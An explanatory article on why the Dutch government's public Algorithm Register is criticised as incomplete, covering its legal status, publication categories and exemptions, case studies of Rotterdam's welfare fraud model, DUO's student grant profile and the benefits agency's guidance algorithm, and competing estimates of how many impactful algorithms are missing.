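# Criticism of the Dutch Algorithm Register as incomplete

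## What the register should contain and what "complete" means

The Dutch Algorithm Register (Algoritmeregister) is a public website on which government bodies in the Netherlands describe the algorithms they use. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (the Interior Ministry, or BZK) runs the site, while ministries, municipalities, provinces, inspectorates and agencies each write the entries for their own algorithms. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations, up from 1,034 and 471 in July 2025.

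Journalists, members of parliament and civil society groups have called the register incomplete, and several controversial systems came to light through reporting, information requests and audits rather than through the register. The ministry itself says on the register's "about" page that the register is "not yet complete". But "incomplete" covers several complaints, and a government body can resolve one without resolving another. Distinguishing them requires knowing what belongs in the register, which is less settled than one would expect.

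### Origins and legal status

The register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and reclaimed large sums from them, which pushed many families into debt. The authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to pick some of the applications it checked. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

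That same month, GroenLinks leader Jesse Klaver proposed a motion for a register of government algorithms. In October 2021, Laurens Dassen of the party Volt proposed a motion for a compulsory register. The Justice Ministry's *Beslisnota bij planning registratie impactvolle algoritmen* (2025), a briefing note for the state secretary, lists both among the motions parliament adopted and links the public demand for openness to the benefits scandal.

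The state secretary announced the government's plan in October 2022 in a letter to parliament, the Interior Ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). The cabinet would make registration compulsory, each body would be responsible for its own register, and a central site would bring the information together. The first version of that site went live in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations, according to *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a user study by the government IT foundation ICTU for the ministry. A later letter, the Interior Ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), puts the launch in early 2022, but this appears to be a mistake because the ministry was still planning the register in October of that year.

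The general legal duty has not been introduced. In the 2025 letter the state secretary judged it not opportune for the time being, a position that a later section assesses. For now there are only agreements between ministries, which bind nobody outside central government. Even within central government they have limited force. Each ministry is responsible for its own entries, and the Economic Affairs Ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2023) adds that independent administrative bodies, which carry out public tasks at arm's length from a minister, decide for themselves how they do their work. Since January 2024, according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024), an organisation that publishes nothing has been able to explain why on its own page of the site, but it is not required to do so.

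The ministry gives the register seven goals, among them more trust in government, less mystery around algorithms, and a stronger position for citizens and companies. Only some of these goals require a full list. A few dozen well-written examples can teach people what a government algorithm is. Another goal is to let outsiders check whether the government follows the law, and for that they need to find the systems most likely to break it.

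### Which algorithms belong in it

On the Algorithm Register's home page, the Interior Ministry defines an algorithm as "a set of rules and instructions that a computer automatically follows" when it calculates an answer. Taken literally, that includes every formula in a government spreadsheet, so what belongs in the register depends on the three publication categories in the ministry's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024).

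Category A covers high-risk AI systems, the kinds that the EU AI Act regulates most strictly short of a ban, such as software that helps select job applicants. Category B covers impactful algorithms, which are not high-risk AI but noticeably affect people or businesses. Following the register's guidelines, *IAMA* (2026), the government's human rights impact assessment for algorithms, defines an algorithm as impactful if it has direct legal effects for people or influences how the government categorises them. The second criterion covers risk profiling, which means scoring or selecting people for checks by characteristics thought to predict fraud or error. A risk score can lead to an inspection even if it has no direct legal effect. In a 2025 written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, ministers confirmed that automated risk selection tools count as impactful and belong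 in the register.

Category C, "other algorithms", is for anything else a body chooses to publish. The Justice Ministry describes these entries as optional but useful for openness towards citizens. The June 2026 dashboard had 41 descriptions in category A, 653 in B and 757 in C (the sum is one more than the total it gave). Just over half of the register is therefore outside the two categories it is mainly for, so growth in the total does not necessarily mean that the important gaps are closing.

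The headline figure of 1,450 is also a count of uses, not distinct algorithms. Under the publication standard, an entry can belong to only one organisation, so two municipalities that buy the same program must each describe it. Since February 2024, suppliers have provided ready-made templates for these descriptions, including several for software that blacks out personal data in documents. The one-organisation rule is sensible for residents who want to know what their own town does, but it makes the total a poor measure of how many different systems the public can now see.

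Papers from 2023 and 2024 use an older scheme with four letters. The Health Ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2024) sets it out: A for high risk under the AI Act, B for impact on the people concerned, C for other reasons to publish, such as demystification or public debate, and D for grounds for an exception. The ministry assigned B to a model that selects health professionals' re-registrations, and C to the national health institute's coronavirus and nitrogen models, a tool that ranks documents for information requests, and a risk model that the health inspectorate uses for nursing and care. Nothing was listed under D because the overview covered only algorithms that the ministry had published or meant to publish.

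Classification involves judgement, as the inspectorate's risk model shows. In April 2026 the Algorithm Register listed another of the inspectorate's tools, a decision tree that helps staff prioritise new care providers, as "impactful". The two tools differ, and the inspectorate may have had good reasons for classifying them differently. But the body that uses an algorithm is the first to decide its category. The government told the Tweede Kamer in 2024 that each body is responsible for classifying its AI systems correctly.

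### What an entry contains

The publication standard divides an entry into general information, responsible use and technical working. The Interior Ministry writes in the standard that no field is truly compulsory yet, because no statutory duty exists. The website treats empty fields in three different ways, which affects how easily a reader notices that something is missing.

| If the body leaves the field empty | Fields |
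|---|---|
| The entry does not go online | Name; short description; organisation; status (in development, in use or retired); contact details; publication category |
| The page displays "field not filled in" | Policy theme; start and end dates; purpose and impact; weighing of advantages and drawbacks; human intervention; risk management; link to the legal basis; names of impact assessments; data used; technical working; supplier |
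| The field disappears from the page | Explanation of the legal basis; link to the privacy processing register; link to the impact assessment itself; reasons for skipping an assessment; link to the data source; link to the source code |

A body can therefore publish an entry with six visible fields, none of which shows what data the algorithm uses or what happens to a person it selects. According to the instructions, the body should also specify types of personal data, such as address, birthplace or age, under "data". Under "human intervention" it should explain how staff use, check and correct the results, or state that nobody does. The field for technical working has room for 5,000 characters on input, method and output. All of this would give a reader a reasonable basis for a question or an objection.

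### What bodies may leave out

The standard does not require entries for algorithms that are in development or retired. Bodies that want to involve citizens early may register an algorithm while it is still in development.

The guidelines also exempt algorithms that automate a manual work instruction. In 2023 the Economic Affairs Ministry applied this exemption to algorithms at the Dutch Emissions Authority that the ministry itself called impactful. They were literal translations of calculation rules in European and Dutch law. Those rules were already public, so the exemption withheld little information. It would withhold more if a body applied it to an internal checklist. For example, an office that used to choose files for inspection with a paper form, and then put the form into software, could argue that it had merely automated a work instruction, even though nobody outside had ever seen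 the form. The ministers' answer on risk selection tools supports registering such software, and that seems the better reading of what the register is for.

Policing is the most contested area. In *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, the justice minister at the time, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2023), argued that openness about an algorithm built for a specific investigation could make that investigation impossible, because criminals would learn the method and tactics behind it. The minister was resisting a motion by the MP Renske Leijten to drop the planned exception for law enforcement, but conceded that the exception did not formally exist because there was not yet a statutory duty to exempt anyone from. By 2025 the Justice Ministry's position was that full publication is impossible only in exceptional cases, and that officials then judge case by case what they can disclose. That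 allows for a partial entry that discloses the tool's existence and purpose but withholds its indicators.

The law that set up the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets forbids disclosure that conflicts with the purpose of its supervision, and the Economic Affairs Ministry warned that this might limit how the authority registers its algorithms. Fraud detection raises a similar concern, because people who know the indicators can avoid them. Still, the government's starting point is that risk selection tools belong in the register, so an organisation that needs to keep an indicator secret should try withholding that detail before it leaves the tool out altogether.

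A practical drawback of all these exceptions is that the register doesn't show when a body has left an algorithm out entirely, so readers cannot tell a justified omission from an oversight.

### Coverage, entry quality and timeliness

This gives three measures of completeness. Coverage is what share of the algorithms that belong in the register have an entry. Entry quality is whether an entry is full, correct and understandable. Timeliness is whether the entry appears while the algorithm is in use and before others expose the algorithm.

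Coverage is the hardest to measure, because it requires a count of the algorithms missing from the register. The dashboard helps only a little. In June 2026 Maastricht, Dordrecht and Zwolle had joined the register but published nothing, while Amsterdam had 69 entries and Utrecht had 45. A zero may mean that a city has not registered its algorithms or that it has none to register. The Health Ministry, for example, reported in 2024 that six of its organisations had no algorithms within the register's scope.

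Entry quality is easier to inspect, and users noticed problems with it early. ICTU interviewed 50 people in May and June 2023, including regulators, researchers, journalists and citizens. "Fewer empty and badly filled fields" was first on ICTU's list of the improvements they requested. Some interviewees knew of data protection impact assessments that the algorithms' entries did not mention, which made them doubt the completeness of the register as a whole. In 2023 the government acknowledged to the Tweede Kamer that a number of entries had unfilled fields, and said that some organisations had since fixed theirs.

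A hypothetical example shows how the three measures differ. In March 2023, a town starts using a points score to choose which welfare recipients get a home visit. A recipient gets two points for irregular income, one for sharing an address with another adult and one for handing in a form late. Software adds up the points each month and puts everyone with three or more on the visiting list.

The town might publish an entry in that same month, describe the tool as "support for planning home visits" and leave the data field blank. That would meet the requirements for coverage and timeliness, but a recipient who read the entry still could not find out that sharing an address raises the chance of a visit.

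Or the town might publish nothing until a newspaper obtains the scoring sheet in 2025, and then post an entry that lists every indicator and weight. Its coverage and entry quality would then be faultless, but the people on the list would have had no entry to read for two years. If the town instead scrapped the score after the newspaper story and never published an entry, its coverage would also be faultless, because a retired algorithm doesn't need one. Someone counting entries in 2026 would find nothing wrong in either case.

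The town's score also shows why the definition of "algorithm" matters so much. Its rules were written by hand, and the software learns nothing from data. The Interior Ministry's *GenAI compliance FAQ* places hand-made decision trees outside the definition of an AI system, and a hand-made points table is in the same position. The score therefore cannot be high-risk AI, however much it affects the person visited. The ministry's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* recognises this type of algorithm and describes work on a shared method for testing bias in profiling algorithms that fall outside the AI Act. In the register, such a score belongs in category B.

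Ministries differed on whether they had promised to register the score. In 2023 the government aimed to have the register "fully filled" by 2025 with every algorithm that met the definition of high-risk AI, which excludes the score. The Economic Affairs Ministry made the same commitment for high-risk AI and offered to register as many impactful algorithms as possible. A few weeks later, the Health Ministry counted both categories A and B as "high-risk algorithms", which includes the score. In 2025 the MP Six Dijkstra put a motion to the Tweede Kamer asking every ministry for a plan to register category B as well as category A, and the Justice Ministry's target that summer covered both. The choice of categories also changes any estimate of the gap. The Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) put coverage at 2 per cent of the estimated total of impactful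 government algorithms, a far larger group than high-risk AI alone.

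## Three algorithms that came to light outside the register

Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for the risk of fraud. DUO, the agency that pays student grants and checks them for misuse, scored students who lived away from home. The benefits agency ranks parents who may need help with large repayments. Rotterdam had stopped using its model before the national register opened in December 2022. DUO used its profile for six months after that, and the benefits agency was still using its algorithm in December 2026.

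### Rotterdam's welfare risk model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and checks some of them each year. From 2017 the city chose whom to check partly by using a machine learning model it had developed with the consulting firm Accenture. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, in its *Methodology*, counted 315 inputs to the model, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status and language skills. According to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of them were caseworkers' own judgements. If a caseworker wrote anything in the comments field, the model received a 1, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

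The city trained the model on 12,707 people it had investigated before, half of whom had broken the rules. The training data did not distinguish deliberate fraud from a mistake on a form. From these cases the software built 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Each new tree corrected errors made by the earlier ones, and the software combined their numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city treated the top tenth as high risk and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others had home visits, and Lighthouse Reports heard that investigators counted toothbrushes during them.

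Lighthouse Reports spent two years obtaining this material. It sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The city gave up the source code voluntarily, which allowed Lighthouse Reports and the broadcaster VPRO to carry out a partial audit, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. Rotterdam released the trained model only after months of negotiation, with a court case in prospect. Citing privacy, the city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The file with the charts accidentally included the real records, without names or postcodes, which gave the journalists part of their evidence. The city confirmed that the disclosure "should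 not have happened".

With the model and the data, they could vary one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. WIRED gives the example of a typical 30-year-old man at place 16,815 on the city's list, where higher numbers mean more suspicion. If the same person were a woman, she would move up 4,542 places. Having two children would add 2,134 places, the end of a long relationship 3,267 and trouble paying bills 1,959. Together, these changes would put her past place 27,000, where the high-risk group began.

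Parents were slightly more than twice as likely as other recipients to be in that group. People who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in it as those who had. Being young raised scores the most, although the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. By the city's own evaluation, the model was 50 per cent better than random selection at finding violations. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the evaluation for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems harsher than the 50 per cent figure warrants. Rotterdam did not release results by group, so the journalists could not check whether the groups with higher scores also broke the rules more often.

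Rotterdam did not have to list the model in the national register, because retired algorithms do not need an entry. The latest date any source gives for when the city stopped using the model is February 2022, ten months before the register opened. The city published an entry anyway, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, and classed the model as a high-risk AI system.

Timeliness is harder to judge because the page gives the date of the last change, 18 July 2024, but not the date of first publication. The entry could have appeared before or after the stories of March 2023. Under "risk management", the city still expects a supervisory committee to start work at the beginning of 2022, which suggests that the passage dates from 2021. The page also links to Rotterdam's own register, where the city may have described the model before the national register existed.

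The entry's main weakness is that it is incomplete. The impact-assessment field is empty, so a reader cannot tell whether the city never did an assessment or failed to list one. The city names two internal databases under "data" instead of the kinds of personal data they contain. It mentions family situation and job skills elsewhere in the entry, but not gender or the caseworkers' judgements. To its credit, the city admits that it could not rule out bias through information such as language skills and that it gave up developing an improved model.

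Rotterdam's entry says that the algorithm did not process nationality, age or health status, but Lighthouse Reports found age among the inputs of the 2020 version and describes the system as scoring people's mental health history. Rotterdam rebuilt the model every year and removed some variables after an external review, so the statement may be true of a later version. But the entry covers the whole period from 2017, and the statement about age appears to be wrong for at least 2020.

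The sources give different end dates as well. Lighthouse Reports writes that the city put the model "on hold" in mid-2021, while WIRED writes that the city suspended it in late 2021. The city may have paused the model in 2021 and recorded a formal end date later, though it also writes that it has not used the algorithm "since the beginning of 2022", which implies use until then. The model's place in the national register doesn't depend on the exact date, but the date matters to someone who received an invitation in the winter of 2021 and wants to know whether a risk score was behind it.

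### DUO's checks on student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a higher grant, and DUO checks whether they live where they are registered. Between 2012 and June 2023 it gave each recipient a risk score from 0 to 180 based on three criteria. Vocational students scored higher than students at universities of applied sciences, who scored higher than those at research universities. Younger students scored higher than older ones, and a short distance to the parents' address raised the score. A DUO employee then went through each region's list in order of score and manually picked students for a home visit, following work instructions.

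Like the hypothetical town's points score in the previous section, DUO's profile had fixed weights and counts as an impactful algorithm, not as AI.

On 21 June 2023 the investigative platform Investico, the news programme NOS op 3 and the Higher Education Press Agency reported on students in disputes with DUO, using evidence from lawyers. Of the 376 students the lawyers had assisted, 367 (97.6 per cent) had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO commissioned from the foundation, which specialises in bias tests. The figure covers only students who had a lawyer, not everyone DUO checked, so it could not prove that the selection was biased. The education minister, Dijkgraaf, nevertheless called it a particularly disturbing signal in a letter that day (Education Ministry, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*,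 2023). The next day he told parliament that DUO would check only random samples until further notice.

The MPs Kwint and Leijten asked why the register contained no algorithms on student finance. The minister, Dijkgraaf, answered that the register was still under development and that filling it carefully took time and staff (*Vragen van de leden Kwint en Leijten*, 2023). It was supposed to hold every algorithm relevant to citizens by 2025. Dijkgraaf added that DUO was working on its entries and would include this profile in its inventory.

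That explains why the register had few entries in 2023, but not why DUO put off registering a profile that led inspectors to visit students' homes. DUO broke no rule, since registration was voluntary and the target date was two years away. Still, DUO used the profile for six months without entering it in the register, which already existed, so the register was neither complete nor timely. The public learned of the problem from journalists.

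#### What the investigations found

Algorithm Audit compared the three criteria with the results of two random samples, one of 387 students in 2014 and one of 293 in 2017. It found no consistent link between misuse of the grant and either education type or age. Distance was linked to misuse, but only for some of the distance bands DUO used. The whole procedure found misuse in 38.9 per cent of checks in 2014 and 35.3 per cent in 2019, against just under 4 per cent in the random samples. But those rates reflect the score and the manual selection together, so they do not show that each criterion was valid.

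DUO held no data on migration background, so the first study could not measure it. In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied group totals covering more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin. The profile labelled the first group high-risk 2.0 times as often, mainly because its members more often took low-level vocational courses or lived close to their parents. Staff picked them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. These students were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that turned up no misuse. Whether the groups differed in actual misuse remains unknown because the random samples were too small.

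The gap therefore widened considerably after the algorithm had scored the students, and an entry that explained only the scoring would not have shown this. The register has a field for human intervention, but it would have been useful here only if it had included DUO's instructions to staff. DUO told them to look for students registered near their parents, even though the score already took distance into account.

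#### Would an entry have helped?

The three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and later in court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no sign that MPs, the ministry, auditors, journalists, lawyers or civil society groups had warned DUO about the risk of bias in them. This suggests that a register entry alone might not have exposed the profile. The consultancy PwC, which carried out the external investigation, did identify four earlier warning signs, and the minister conceded that the ministry and DUO had not responded to them.

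An entry with an empty assessment field, for a profile that selects people for home visits, would still have given an MP or a journalist something specific to ask about. Dijkgraaf told Kwint and Leijten that DUO had not carried out a data protection impact assessment when it introduced the profile, because the requirement dates from 2018, and the minister mentioned no later assessment. DUO had only asked the Government Audit Service, central government's internal auditor, to look at the privacy safeguards in 2022.

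The register was also of little use to the government itself. Stultiens, Tseggai and colleagues (2024) asked, in *Vragen van de leden Stultiens, Tseggai en Kathmann*, for a list of all government profiles that used education level as a sign of fraud. The government replied in June that year that it had no complete overview and hoped to get one by filling the register. It had searched the register and found no fraud-detection algorithm that named education type. Yet ministers knew of at least one such profile, because DUO had used it until a year earlier.

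The government raised the concern about evasion in the same answer, but DUO's experience offers little support for it. DUO's criteria were already public in 2014 and 2019, and in each year more than a third of its checks found misuse. But few students will have read the letters to parliament, and a searchable register might have reached more of them.

#### What happened afterwards

The cabinet apologised in March 2024. In the Tweede Kamer debate *Fraudebestrijding door DUO* on 21 March, Dijkgraaf repeated the apology, acknowledged indirect discrimination and thanked the journalists for raising the matter. Later that year the Data Protection Authority ruled that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and unlawful because the criteria had no objective justification, the trade publication Computable reported. Amnesty International called for strict regulation of risk profiling in *Roekeloze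 risicoprofilering* (2024).

In November 2024 the cabinet decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks since 2012. In the Education Ministry's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), it accepted that the State was liable for the damage. About 10,000 students who had faced a financial penalty are to be offered €2,000 each plus interest, and about 12,000 who had only had a home visit are to be offered €500 each. The ministry expects to spend around €80 million on this, half of it on administration.

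DUO now uses the register. Its entry for another algorithm, *Passport alerts*, describes how DUO selects debtors whom the authorities may refuse a new passport. The entry, which DUO last changed in June 2026, lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment. The old grant profile, which led to penalties for some 10,000 students, does not appear to have an entry. It does not need one because it is retired, so a count of missing entries today would not include it. In April 2026, DUO and the ministry were still working on a new checking process. If that process again selects students by risk, DUO could publish an entry for it before the first home visit.

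### The benefits agency's list of parents who may need help

The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, pays childcare benefit in advance, so parents whose income or childcare hours change during the year may have to pay a lot of it back. After the childcare benefits scandal, the cabinet promised better service, and the agency began offering personal guidance to parents likely to face large repayments. It finds most of them with an algorithm named after the service, Persoonlijk begeleiden.

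*Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2024 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2025), by the Court of Audit, the independent auditor of central government, traces how the algorithm developed. In 2020 the agency introduced a model to predict payment problems, but soon halted it because privacy safeguards were missing, and restarted it in 2021. An evaluation then showed that the agency was also offering help to parents who could easily afford to repay. In 2022 the agency replaced the prediction with a simpler search. The current version ranks parents by the number of outstanding repayment demands for childcare benefit and takes their ability to pay into account. Staff contact the parents on the list, who are free to decline.

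The service has clear benefits. The agency had approached 7,885 parents since 2022, and staff estimated that the algorithm accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of their contacts. By June 2024, 1,841 parents had completed the programme. Corrections to their applications had lowered the repayment in 536 cases and raised it in 296. The Court of Audit concluded that the agency could not offer the service without the algorithm.

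But the auditors also found serious defects when they tested the algorithm against 55 risks. The agency had no up-to-date data protection impact assessment, which breached the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. It did not test for indirect discrimination, and its controls on access and changes to the software were weak. The auditors worried most about how the agency handled information from parents. Staff who offered guidance also worked in supervision teams, and their notes went into a system that colleagues who handle fraud could read. The Court of Audit could not rule out that a conversation about help might lead to a fraud investigation. It expected the minister to make improvements during 2025.

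On 5 December 2026 de Volkskrant reported that the agency was still using the algorithm despite its defects and had not registered it. The news agency ANP summarised the story in Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The newspaper's complaint about registration was new, because the Court of Audit had not raised it in its section on the algorithm.

The algorithm belongs in category B because the agency uses it to sort parents by financial vulnerability, which is the kind of categorising that makes an algorithm impactful. The 296 parents whose repayments went up also felt a direct financial effect, even if the correction was right. The argument that it belongs in the optional category C, because an offer of voluntary help does not noticeably affect anyone, is therefore hard to defend. Its absence from the register is a failure of coverage in the strict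 sense, because the agency is using it now and the public cannot look it up. The register also failed on timeliness, since auditors and a newspaper described the algorithm first.

A register entry might not have revealed the auditors' most worrying finding, because the agency would have written the entry itself and the publication standard has no separate field for who else can read the data. But parents could have learned how they came to be on the list, and the fields for risk management and impact assessments would have given them reason to ask what the agency did with their answers.

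ANP's summary contains no reply from the agency. Its closest known position comes from the earlier investigation, when it acknowledged to the Court of Audit that it did not meet all the requirements for responsible use of algorithms and had drawn up a schedule for working through its many algorithms. Persoonlijk begeleiden did not have the highest priority, partly because it offered a service and partly because the agency wanted to develop a new predictive algorithm. This explains the slow repairs, but it is a weaker reason for the missing register entry, because an organisation can publish a description with six completed fields long before it finishes an impact assessment.

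## How much is missing

Individual cases cannot show how many other algorithms are missing from the register. Working that out would take a full list of the algorithms that belong in it, which nobody has. In *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)* (2023), two MPs asked State Secretary Van Huffelen how many high-risk algorithms central government used. Van Huffelen replied in July 2023 that the government did not know, and that filling the register should provide the answer. The government therefore had no separate total to check the register against.

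After the government had screened its algorithms for discrimination, an MP asked in a Tweede Kamer debate what that screening had been worth if ministers still could not name the algorithms they had.

### The estimate of 2 per cent

*Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes*, published by the transparency group Open State Foundation in December 2024, estimates that Dutch government bodies have 16,000 impactful algorithms. It multiplies the number of government bodies, 1,600, by ten, the average number of impactful algorithms per body according to the developers of the government's human rights impact assessment. The register had 610 entries on 2 December 2024. Of these, 286 were impactful, which is 1.8 per cent of the estimated total.

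The estimate is imprecise for two reasons. The estimated total of 16,000 includes high-risk AI systems, but Open State left the 25 registered ones out of its count of registered algorithms. Including them raises coverage to 1.9 per cent. The total also includes algorithms in development, which do not need an entry.

The assumed average matters far more. The developers put it at around 5 for a small municipality, around 20 for a large one and 20 to 30 for an agency that carries out policy. Municipalities make up 342 of the 1,600 bodies, so almost four fifths of the estimated 16,000 algorithms would have to be at other bodies, of which Open State had no inventory. The table repeats the calculation with lower averages and with the 653 impactful algorithms that the Algorithm Register listed in June 2026.

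| Assumed average per body | Implied total | Coverage, December 2024 | Coverage, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,000 | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 8,000 | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 3,200 | 8.9% | 20.4% |
| 1 | 1,600 | 17.9% | 40.8% |

The 2 per cent figure is an estimate that depends on the assumed average number of impactful algorithms per body. Halving that average would double the estimated coverage. But even with an average as low as one per body, the register would still have lacked more than half of all impactful algorithms in June 2026.

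### The finding of 5 per cent

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, published in October 2024, the Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies to list the AI systems they were using or had experimented with in the previous five years. They reported 433, of which 22 (5 per cent) were in the register.

This figure is easy to misread, because many of the 433 systems did not need an entry. The bodies were using only 120, while 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended, and five had an unknown status. If all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register would cover 18 per cent of the systems in use. Registration would also be optional for some of the 120, since the bodies mostly used AI for work that does not directly involve the public, such as searching internal documents or transcribing interviews.

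The 5 per cent figure may be too high, because the bodies drew up their own lists and the Court of Audit did not check whether these were correct or complete. Any system that a body left out of both its list and the register would lower the percentage.

Open State cited the 5 per cent as another estimate of the share of government algorithms in the register, but the Court of Audit counted only AI systems, and only at bodies it had chosen for their impact on people and businesses. Open State tried to estimate all impactful algorithms across the whole government, including simple ones with hand-written rules. Its total would include DUO's old risk profile, which was not AI, and exclude an experiment with transcription software, which the Court of Audit would count. One percentage therefore does not confirm the other just because both are low.

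The 120 systems that the Court of Audit counted in use come to fewer than two per body, and 88 per cent of the bodies used three or fewer. If a typical body really has ten impactful algorithms, as Open State's average suggests, most of them must be ordinary rule-based software.

### Which bodies register and which do not

Coverage varies widely between public bodies. In December 2024, municipalities had published 430 of the 610 entries and ministries only 22. Open State had expected at least 150 from the 15 ministries, or ten each, but five ministries had published none. The comparison probably makes central government look worse than it was, because the 22 entries do not seem to include those from the large agencies under the ministries, such as customs.

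A low number of entries also does not always mean that algorithms are missing. In *Brief van de Minister-President, Minister van Algemene Zaken*, Schoof (2025), the prime minister at the time, reported that his own ministry had finished its inventory in 2024, found one impactful algorithm and registered it. By its own inventory, the ministry's coverage was therefore complete with one entry.

The Finance Ministry has published the numbers that are missing almost everywhere else. In the Finance Ministry's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025), from June of that year, it gave the number of impactful algorithms at each of its organisations as well as the number of entries:

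- Customs had identified 48 impactful algorithms and published all 48.
- The tax authority had 84. It had dealt with 39 of them, combining some, which produced 35 entries.
- The benefits agency had 26, after combining similar ones, and had published five entries.
- The ministry's policy department had eight, plus 11 optional ones, and had published ten entries in total.

The ministry had dealt with at most 100 of its 166 impactful algorithms, or 60 per cent. This maximum assumes that all the benefits agency's entries, and as many as possible of the policy department's, were for impactful algorithms. It is far above 2 per cent, but it covers only one ministry, and one that has made an inventory. Open State's assumed average of ten is also very rough, since the tax authority alone had more than eight times that number.

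Customs finished registering its algorithms while the benefits agency had barely begun, although both belong to the same ministry and were equally free not to register. The Finance Ministry attributed the benefits agency's delay partly to new algorithms and partly to a staff shortage. The agency planned to publish 11 of its impactful algorithms in 2025 and the rest in 2026. Dagblad010 reported that its algorithm for finding parents who may need help was still unregistered on 5 December 2026.

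The number of municipalities with at least one entry rose from 114 in December 2024 to about 200 in June 2026. By then, 11 of the 12 provinces had also published at least one entry. But only six of the 25 safety regions, which organise the fire service and disaster response, had done so, and only two of the 25 regional public health services. The Data Protection Authority noted in February 2026 that smaller organisations more often lag behind on transparency because of limited capacity. That may explain part of the pattern, though some of these bodies may have little to register.

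### The ten largest municipalities

Large cities should have fewer problems with capacity. Bagchi (2025) examined how the ten largest municipalities complied with privacy law when using algorithms. The study, *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, was done for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and is dated 26 November 2025. It begins with a count of the municipalities' register entries. The last column adds the Algorithm Register's count from June 2026.

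| Municipality | In use, 2025 | All entries, 2025 | All entries, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 46 | 66 | 69 |
| Rotterdam | 17 | 18 | 28 |
| The Hague | 26 | 37 | 43 |
| Utrecht | 34 | 41 | 45 |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Groningen | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Tilburg | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Almere | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Breda | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Amsterdam is unlikely to have used 46 times as many algorithms as Almere. Almere's jump from one entry to 15 suggests that its earlier figure was low mostly because it had not registered algorithms it was using. Bagchi also found that nearly all cities use software for parking checks and for automatic face recognition in passport checks, but only some register it.

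To find algorithms outside the register, Bagchi sent each city a request under the Dutch open government act. The act covers only documents that already exist, so Bagchi could not demand a list of algorithms. Bagchi instead asked for impact assessments and bias analyses of risk-profiling and fraud-detection algorithms that the city had used since January 2022 in social services or enforcement.

Only Nijmegen answered within the legal time limit. Rotterdam did not reply to the request or to a formal warning, then published some documents without comment after seven months. The Hague and Breda had taken more than six months and still sent no documents when Bagchi wrote the report. Eindhoven first called the request too large, then said a month later that it did not use such algorithms. Almere also said it used none. Bagchi could analyse documents on 11 algorithms from four cities: Amsterdam,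 Groningen, Nijmegen and Utrecht. Seven of the algorithms were for detecting rule-breaking and four were for offering help.

The best evidence of a gap comes from Tilburg. It had no impact assessments to send, although it used several algorithms of the kind Bagchi had asked about. None of its 13 register entries described a profiling or fraud-detection algorithm, so Tilburg had left out the algorithms most likely to harm someone.

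Rotterdam's audit office had identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms, while the city had 18 entries in the register, though the two counts may use different definitions. Breda had no entries, even though the investigative platform Follow the Money had reported in 2024 on the city's searches for fraud and organised crime in poor neighbourhoods. According to that report, the city combined data on residents without a legal basis and made intrusive home visits as a result. Some parts of that method may not count as an algorithm. Bagchi notes that some of the documents cities sent in were about data analysis and not about an algorithm in the strict sense.

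Bits of Freedom campaigns for compulsory registration, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and Bagchi acknowledges that public documents give only a partial picture. The study had usable documents from four cities, so it cannot produce a coverage percentage. But it found that a striking number of cities struggled to work out which impactful algorithms they were using. A city without a list of these algorithms cannot register them all, even if it wants to.

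### What the published entries leave out

Even published entries can tell readers very little. *Beyond transparency*, an article published in the IT governance journal Compact during the register's first year, gives the example of an entry for an algorithm that recognises licence plates. In the field on proportionality, the public body had written only "No, this is an addition to manual enforcement." Amsterdam has an entry for a programme that once used an algorithm to predict which young people would commit crimes, but Bagchi found that the entry does not make clear what kind of algorithm it was.

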